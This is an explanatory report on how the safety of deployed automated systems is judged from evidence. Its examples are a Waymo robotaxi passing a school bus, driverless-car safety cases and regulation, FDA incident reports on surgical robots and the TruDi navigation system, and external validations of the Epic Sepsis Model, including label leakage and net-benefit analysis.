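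The same problem involved people outside the car in an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance service a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop signs were still out, and the car behind it followed.

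System-safety analysis examines why one wrong answer from the agent was enough to cause the event, instead of treating it as human error and retraining the agent. The car had already done the right thing and had enough evidence of a school bus to ask about one, but its designers had given a person more than a thousand miles away the power to overrule the safer option with a single word. A different design could have kept the car waiting until the bus moved or a second agent confirmed the answer. What the agent could see and how much time there was would also matter, and NHTSA had asked Waymo for video of remote assistance in such incidents. An outside auditor has found that the remote assistance programme follows industry best practice, but that does not establish how much authority each answer should have.

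Whether an accident counts as a failed component or a bad interaction depends partly on how it is described. If Waymo's requirements for its planning software said that the car must never move off early at a stopped bus, then the planner failed. Leveson's approach is most useful for finding hazards that nobody has yet thought to count. It doesn't give the probability of an accident, so a deployer comparing a robotaxi with a human driver still needs crash rates.

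### Safety cases and rules for driverless cars

Waymo relies on its safety case, rather than its crash statistics, to show that its cars are safe enough. The safety case's top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Before each software release, the company evaluates the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations against acceptance criteria. It later uses crash rates to check whether the process worked. The August 2025 release must have gone through this process, and so did the fix, which Waymo describes as successfully validated. The fix's failure weakens the claim that Waymo's validation can detect a specific fault before passengers and pedestrians encounter it. Koopman concludes that the safety argument has collapsed, but that goes too far for injuries in general, where the record remains very good.

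UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020, sets out what such a safety case should contain. Koopman was one of its main contributors. The standard gives developers long lists of hazards and pitfalls to consider, requires independent assessment, and calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the case. It prescribes no test or maximum crash rate. For the claim that a car stays stopped for buses that are loading, an indicator could be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters. When the number exceeds its limit, the claim is in doubt and the developer has to respond, even if no one has been hurt. Waymo did monitor such events, since its engineers noticed the rise in October, but the recall report gives no threshold at which the company would have stopped driving near buses.

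The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, has been preparing international rules for automated driving. Its draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. The forum aimed to adopt the rules in June 2026, but whether it met that date is unconfirmed. A regulation adopted then could not take effect before about the start of 2027, because countries have at least six months to object. The forum plans one version for countries such as those of the European Union, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, and another for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

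Under American self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal agency has to agree before it goes on the road. NHTSA can later investigate and order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but not how well a computer drives. An ordinary car fitted with self-driving equipment, like Waymo's, can therefore comply with all of them regardless of how its software behaves near a school bus.

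Cars without a steering wheel are harder to certify because some standards assume a human driver. Amazon's Zoox received an exemption in 2026 for paid rides in Las Vegas. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, as compliant. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reported that NHTSA opened an audit query on an estimated 1,000 of these vehicles as soon as the first ones began work in Austin. The agency is examining the technical data behind the certification and whether Tesla assumed that certain standards did not apply. NHTSA is also rewriting some of those standards to remove what it calls unnecessary barriers to purpose-built robotaxis.

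| Approach | Who decides that the car is safe enough | Main evidence | When an outside authority can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety case | Waymo | tests of each release against its own criteria | not part of the process |
| UL 4600 | the developer, with an independent assessor | a safety case with indicators for its claims | not part of the standard |
| UN draft, approval version | a national authority | safety case, audit, tests and reports from use | before sale and afterwards |
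| US federal rules | the manufacturer | compliance with equipment standards | after the car is on the road |

These approaches also differ in what they compare the car with. Waymo's public figures use the average driver over all miles. Koopman's criterion requires a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, so a good record at intersections cannot compensate for a bad one at school buses. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also refers to careful and competent drivers, but it asks for an equivalent level of safety overall. Koopman's version is harder to satisfy and much harder to measure, because it needs a separate count of encounters for every situation that matters, for human drivers as well as for robotaxis. The audit of the Cybercab involves neither comparison, so passing or failing it would not establish how well the car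 drives.

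## Surgical robots and the evidence from incident reports

Waymo records the miles its cars drive, so its crash rates have a known denominator. For surgical robots, much of the public evidence consists of reports that people file when something goes wrong, so it leaves out operations that go well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, the agency receives several hundred thousand a year. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to report suspected device-related harm, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily.

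### Fourteen years of reports

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Alemzadeh, the lead author, also worked on the 2017 paper, and Nancy Leveson was a co-author. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a recent review, still calls their data the most comprehensive available.

Most of the reports concern the da Vinci robot. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot turns the movements of the surgeon's hands and wrists into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient. These robots planned no movements of their own, so the study is evidence about surgical robots in general and not about learned components.

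The researchers searched 2.9 million database records for the names of surgical robots and their makers, then removed duplicates. Much of each report is free text, so they wrote a program to extract the type of operation, the malfunction, the injury and what the surgical team did next. The program used dictionaries of medical and technical terms, and rules for negation so that "no injury" would not count as an injury. The researchers checked its output by hand at every step.

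The incident reports covered 10,624 events, 98 percent of them reported by manufacturers and distributors. The events included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 160 cases, the reporter described an injury but filed it as a malfunction or as "other". American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the same period, so there were roughly six reports per 1,000 procedures.

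The number of reports a year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while procedures rose tenfold. Injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards, so most of the extra growth came from malfunction reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues suspect much of the late rise reflects changes in reporting. The manufacturer changed its reporting practice in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery.

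### Causes and recoveries

To study causes, the team read the reports of 86 deaths and 410 injuries from the years up to 2012. The people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7 percent to mistakes by staff, and gave no cause for nearly a third. Malfunctions played a part in 62 percent of the injuries. Since nearly all the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, these attributions are mostly the companies' own.

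A closer reading showed that events often had more than one cause. In one chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon decided to hold the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame this kind of error on poor training and troubleshooting procedures, which replacing the electronic part would not have fixed.

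The team had to interrupt the operation in 1,104 events. They restarted the robot in 334 cases, switched to a conventional technique in 780 and postponed the operation in 270, sometimes doing more than one. Staff discovered another 1,019 faults before the operation began, and only 22 of those led to a postponement or a change of technique.

### Putting a cost on outcomes

Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed using such records to estimate how harmful a surgical robot's possible outcomes are. Like other cyber-physical systems, the robot has too many possible outcomes to judge one by one, because tissue moves and stretches, instruments fail, and surgeons work differently. Developers can instead group past incidents by type and examine how each type affected patients and operations.

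The counts from Alemzadeh and colleagues allow a rough version of this:

| Malfunction | Reports | Share with injury or death | Share with switch to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 4.5% | 62% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 6.5% | 53% |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Electrical sparks, or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 17.4% | 1.6% |
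| Instruments moving without a command, or not working | 1,078 | 5.0% | 8.6% |

If a developer assigns a loss of 100 to an injury or death and 5 to a change of technique, the average loss is about 7.6 for a system error and 17.5 for an electrical fault, although the electrical fault hardly ever interrupts the operation. A developer who looked only at interruptions would work on the wrong problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh wanted to use this kind of analysis to direct safety measures to the situations where errors hurt people. They also suggested simulating rare events, such as noisy sensors or a novice's wrong commands, to see how often a learning algorithm still makes a safe decision.

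The estimated shares of faults that cause injury are probably too high, because people are more likely to report a fault that injured someone. Malfunction rates published by individual hospitals average 3 percent of procedures, while the FDA reports imply 0.46 percent. If electrical faults are as under-reported as malfunctions in general, and every injury reaches the database, about 2.7 percent of electrical faults cause injury, rather than 17.4 percent. Under-reporting may also differ between types of fault, which could change how they rank by share causing injury.

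A larger problem is that the records describe robots under a surgeon's direct control. A learned controller that plans its own stitches could fail in ways that have never occurred. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the training data for such controllers often come from skilled surgeons performing elementary tasks, and so leave out much of what happens in a real operation. Incident reports can't be used to estimate the harm from an outcome nobody has seen, or the probability of any outcome.

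### What reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented report can show that a failure is possible. If a report describes an instrument moving without a command, engineers have a hazard to investigate, however often it happens. They can also use details of how the event unfolded and what the team tried to improve training and design. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, used 521 reports in this way and found that hardware failures during the operation made up 56 percent of the events.

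In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often events occur, track rates over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has to verify the reports, and the database does not record how often a device is used. A report also does not show that the device caused the harm. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, counted 31 complications since 2014 serious enough to need at least drug treatment or a transfusion, but they could not calculate a complication rate because they did not know how many staplers surgeons had used.

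Alemzadeh and colleagues took the number of procedures from the manufacturer's annual reports and investor presentations, and they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for problems during robotic surgery, but less reasonable for harm caused by the robot, since many of the reported deaths may have been unrelated to it. They found 52 deaths per 100,000 procedures in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The gap is too large to be chance, but it may not be due to the robot, because the operations in the first group are harder and the data include no patients who had the same operations without a robot.

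Comparing reports before and after a software change is harder still. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = procedures × malfunction rate × share of malfunctions reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device had 10 reports in the year before an update and 100 in the year after. At least three explanations fit:

| Situation | Procedures | Malfunction rate | Share reported | Reports |
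|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |
| After, if the update changed nothing | 40,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 100 |
| After, if it made the device five times worse | 20,000 | 2.5% | 20% | 100 |
| After, if it made the device twice as good | 40,000 | 0.25% | 100% | 100 |

Sales or usage records would narrow this down. If procedures are known to have risen fourfold, and the share of malfunctions reported rose by a factor between 1 and 5, then the malfunction rate is between 0.5 and 2.5 times what it was, so the device could still be better or worse than before. To settle the question, the manufacturer would need to find malfunctions without waiting for reports, for instance by checking device logs from a random sample of operations under each software version.

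### Machine learning in a sinus navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly its first three years, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 since the change. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

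After adjusting for the longer second period, the number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold. Reuters does not say how many operations were performed in either period, and publicity about the new feature may have made surgeons more willing to blame it. The reports therefore justify an investigation but do not show that the software became less safe.

Two patients who had strokes after an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, have sued. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about TruDi. One plaintiff claims that the device "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not review the supporting documents, and the figure means little unless we know what the company measured.

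Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events occurred, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Integra is right that the reports can prove only that TruDi was in use, but because of the same gaps in the data, the company has no public evidence that the update was safe.

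The role of the learned component is also unclear. Acclarent described it as software that labels parts of the patient's anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. In most of the alleged injuries, the system reportedly displayed the wrong instrument position. A different part of the system may calculate that position, so even if the error were confirmed, machine learning might not have caused it.

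Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports since 2021 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI, and only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Follow-up can greatly change how a report is interpreted. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that its device had missed one, and that some of the others were due to how the data were displayed. It declined to explain each case fully, so outsiders can't fully check its conclusions.

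### When a surgeon can catch the error

The usual safeguard for all these devices is the surgeon, who can ignore the display, stop the robot or finish the operation by hand. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe supervised automation, rather than full autonomy, as current practice. For example, a robot may propose a plan for a row of stitches that a surgeon can inspect. Approving the plan at the start is not enough, because the tissue moves and the plan has to be updated during the stitching.

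Supervision requires the surgeon to notice the error, have time to act and have a safe alternative. The FDA reports suggest that the first condition matters a great deal. System errors and video failures, which leave a frozen robot or a black screen that a team cannot overlook, made up only 7 percent of the events but 59 percent of the changes to another technique. Part of the difference arises because some other faults need only a new instrument. A spark, however, can burn tissue before anyone can respond.

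A plausible but wrong navigation display is more dangerous than a blank one. In one of the TruDi cases, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, the surgeon had no reason to stop. Surgeons can check a navigation system only by comparing it with something else, such as a visible landmark or a second measurement, but they most want navigation where landmarks are hard to see.

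Better automation can also weaken supervision. Suppose a robot makes an error in 1 stitch out of 100 and an attentive surgeon catches 95 percent of the errors. That leaves five uncaught errors in every 10,000 stitches. An improved robot errs in only 1 stitch out of 1,000, but the surgeon has come to trust it and catches just 40 percent of its errors, which leaves six uncaught errors in every 10,000 stitches. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing the robot alone cannot establish that the robot and surgeon are safe together. Too many false alarms can also dull attention, a problem known as alert fatigue.

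Finally, the surgeon has to be able to take over from the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues list inexperience with emergencies and poor troubleshooting among the factors in the worst events. Surgeons who rarely operate without a robot may lose the skill they need to take over.

Robots that perform whole surgical steps by themselves have so far produced little evidence that applies to patients. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on recordings of surgeons had clipped and cut the necessary vessels on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, with no failures. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 percent, and an organ outside the body does not bleed or move with breathing. The FDA scheduled a workshop for December 2026 on weighing the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote functions (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues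 draft guidance for surgical robots*).

### How the FDA clears these devices

FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) places surgical robots in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Most Class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986* records one such clearance for Intuitive Surgical, the maker of da Vinci, in March 2026. The FDA took 89 days, and the company had 198 other 510(k) clearances on record.

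A new type of device with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA then sets conditions for that type, and later devices can cite the first one as their predicate. In *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, Eydis (2026) reports a De Novo decision for a system that builds a three-dimensional model of a joint from scans and overlays it on live video during keyhole surgery.

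Most AI-enabled devices do not have to be tested on patients before sale. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers instead cite older devices that had no AI. An older device's record is reasonable evidence about the parts that stay the same, but it contains no information about how a newly added model fails. A 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of authorization, which Reuters describes as about twice the rate for devices under similar rules. Recalls also depend on how hard a company looks for faults, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

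The FDA has less capacity to look for such faults itself. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and continues to recruit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalize both its guidance on AI-enabled devices, in draft since January 2025, and its new draft guidance on surgical robots. In the surgical robot draft, the agency asks for evidence on areas including delay, control of instrument position, software, clinical data and training.

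### Updating a model after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would slow improvements to a model that the developer expects to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance, as part of the original submission. The plan describes the intended modifications and includes a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without a new submission. Other changes go through the usual process.

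For a navigation system, a plan might allow retraining on images from more brands of scanner. The protocol could require that the new version locate the carotid artery to within 1 millimetre on held-back scans from every brand, and that it do no worse than the old version for any group of patients. Because the manufacturer commits to these limits before seeing the results, it cannot quietly relax a requirement that the new model fails. But the FDA is approving a method of testing, and a fault that the tests do not cover will go undetected in every update. The plan therefore needs to include monitoring of real operations and a way to withdraw an update.

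This arrangement does not easily fit devices built on a supplier's general-purpose model, which may change without notice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes in a non-binding discussion paper of August 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, and to treat continuous supervision by a clinician differently from full autonomy.

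The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some failures appear only in ordinary use. It would also expose the first patients to hazards that a trial might have found. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the monitoring. If the FDA relied mainly on voluntary, unverified reports, it could receive a hundred and still not know whether a software update had made surgery more dangerous. To find out, manufacturers would at least have to count the operations performed with each software version and check a sample of them for unreported errors.

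## A hospital sepsis alert tested outside its developer's data

Unlike the FDA's incident reports, electronic health records cover every patient, so a hospital can count a model's correct predictions as well as its errors. Researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, a decision-support tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4 percent rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and clinicians still miss many cases.

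### What the model predicted

Epic Systems sells the patient record software that 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 as part of that software. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs from the patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

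The developers used more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

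Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that by 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. Most of what they knew about its accuracy came from Epic. One user told the reporter Aquino in 2019 that the company's figures did not surprise him, because the aim was to miss nobody. According to those figures, 93 percent of patients without an alert were free of sepsis at a threshold of 4, and 97 percent at a threshold of 40. The percentage should have fallen, because raising the threshold moves higher-risk patients into the group without an alert.

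### The 2021 validation

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis alert. They studied 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. The validation was external because none of Epic's development data came from Michigan. The team identified sepsis using a definition based on national surveillance criteria, diagnosis codes and signs of organ failure, then compared the results with each patient's scores before the onset of sepsis.

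The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the counts were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Alerts would have gone out for 18 percent of all hospitalizations but only 33 percent of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with an alert to find one with sepsis. In most of the 843 sepsis cases with an alert, they had already started treatment. Only 183 of these patients had not received timely antibiotics, so there would have been 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have brought forward.

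In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

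Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It argued that their threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

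Epic was right that no single threshold suits every team, but 6 is within the range Epic itself recommends. That threshold missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The alerts could have helped the 183 patients, but whether helping one such patient justifies 38 alerts depends on what staff do when an alert appears.

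Michigan might have been an unusual place to test the model, so results from elsewhere matter. A study of nine hospitals, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. In two county emergency departments, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a median warning time of zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7 percent, which means that nearly all the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance,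 so the average is a poor forecast for the next hospital.

### Predictions made after clinicians act

A warning is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record, and the score rises at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An ordinary evaluation counts the 10:15 score as a correct prediction made 45 minutes early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

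Machine learning researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured it on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. (Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.) In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition.

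| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the definition and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs, which included antibiotics, reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

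Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Records are also thinner early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. Much of the decline therefore comes from predicting earlier with less information. The cut-off may also be too strict, since a doctor can order a lactate test without specifically suspecting sepsis.

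### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, so the 2021 result describes the older version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics close together) and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own records. In an early outside test by Currey and Tarabichi in 2025, in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1.

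Wong and colleagues then tested the model at four health systems, on 227,091 encounters. Each system had tuned it to its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers chose the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians act | Score that catches 60% | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
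| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. The required score varied so much between sites that a threshold copied from Emory would have missed many more cases at Michigan.

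Some features of the design make the model look better than it is. Version 2's alerts were live during the study, while version 1 ran in the background. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can help make a patient count as a sepsis case. Recorded sepsis did not rise after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small. A larger problem is that the analysis left out between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, where the loss was greatest, catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching about 42 percent of all cases.

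The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and found an AUROC of 0.89. Two-thirds of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3 percent of these visits involved sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Comparing 0.89 with the 0.63 from 2021, which came from hospitalized patients, therefore exaggerates the improvement.

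Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before a blood culture or antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC was 0.75. Kamran and colleagues had found that a lactate test was the first sign of treatment in nearly half of sepsis cases, so this result makes it less clear that version 2 has solved the timing problem.

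The result also depends on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, reported in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Taking the highest score per hospitalization gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They also tested hourly predictions of whether a patient would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. This gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

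### Net benefit

An AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a deployer needs to know whether acting on the alerts does more good than harm. Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, addresses this by weighing false alarms against correct ones:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number with sepsis and an alert, FP the number with an alert but no sepsis, and p the risk of sepsis at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

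The weight p/(1 − p) follows from defining p as the risk at which treatment only just becomes worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has sepsis, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treating a patient whose risk is p brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. These are equal at the threshold, so H/B = p/(1 − p). A doctor who would treat at a risk of 10 percent, but no lower, accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm has a weight of one-ninth.

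With the 2021 counts and p = 8 percent, the weight is 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. The net benefit of the alert is

843/38,455 − (6,128/38,455) × 0.087 = 0.0219 − 0.0139 = 0.0081 (before rounding)

This is worth as much as treating eight patients with sepsis per 1,000 hospitalizations and nobody unnecessarily. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone catches all 2,552 cases but also treats 35,903 patients without sepsis, and its net benefit is −0.0148. The comparison changes with p:

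| Risk at which treatment is worthwhile (p) | Net benefit per 1,000: treat on alert | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.0 | 37.5 | 0 | everyone |
| 6% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 0 | on alert |
| 8% | 8.1 | −14.8 | 0 | on alert |
| 10% | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 | on alert |
| 20% | −17.9 | −167.0 | 0 | no one |

Following the alert is the best of the three choices only when p lies between about 5.4 and 12.1 percent. The upper limit is the share of patients with an alert who had sepsis, 843 out of 6,971. If treatment is worthwhile only at a higher risk than that, an alert is not enough reason to treat. The lower limit is the share of patients without an alert who had sepsis, 1,709 out of 31,484. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 5 percent, those patients should be treated too.

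The same arithmetic applies to the later studies. At the 60 percent setting, version 2 is the best choice for p between roughly 2 and 13 percent at Michigan, and between 3 and 26 percent in Oregon. Michigan's upper limit has barely changed since 2021, although the AUROC is much higher. Before clinicians acted, 5 percent of version 1's alerts were correct, and 4.9 percent of patients had sepsis. The lower and upper limits are therefore nearly equal, so for almost any p the hospital would do at least as well by treating everyone or no one.

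A decision curve plots net benefit against p. In the standard version, clinicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds p, so the alert threshold changes with p. This works well only if the predicted risks are accurate, but a score of 60 on Epic's scale does not mean a 60 percent risk. Dutta and colleagues drew decision curves for version 2 and found a net benefit only at low values of p, where false alarms carry little weight.

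### What the calculation assumes about treatment

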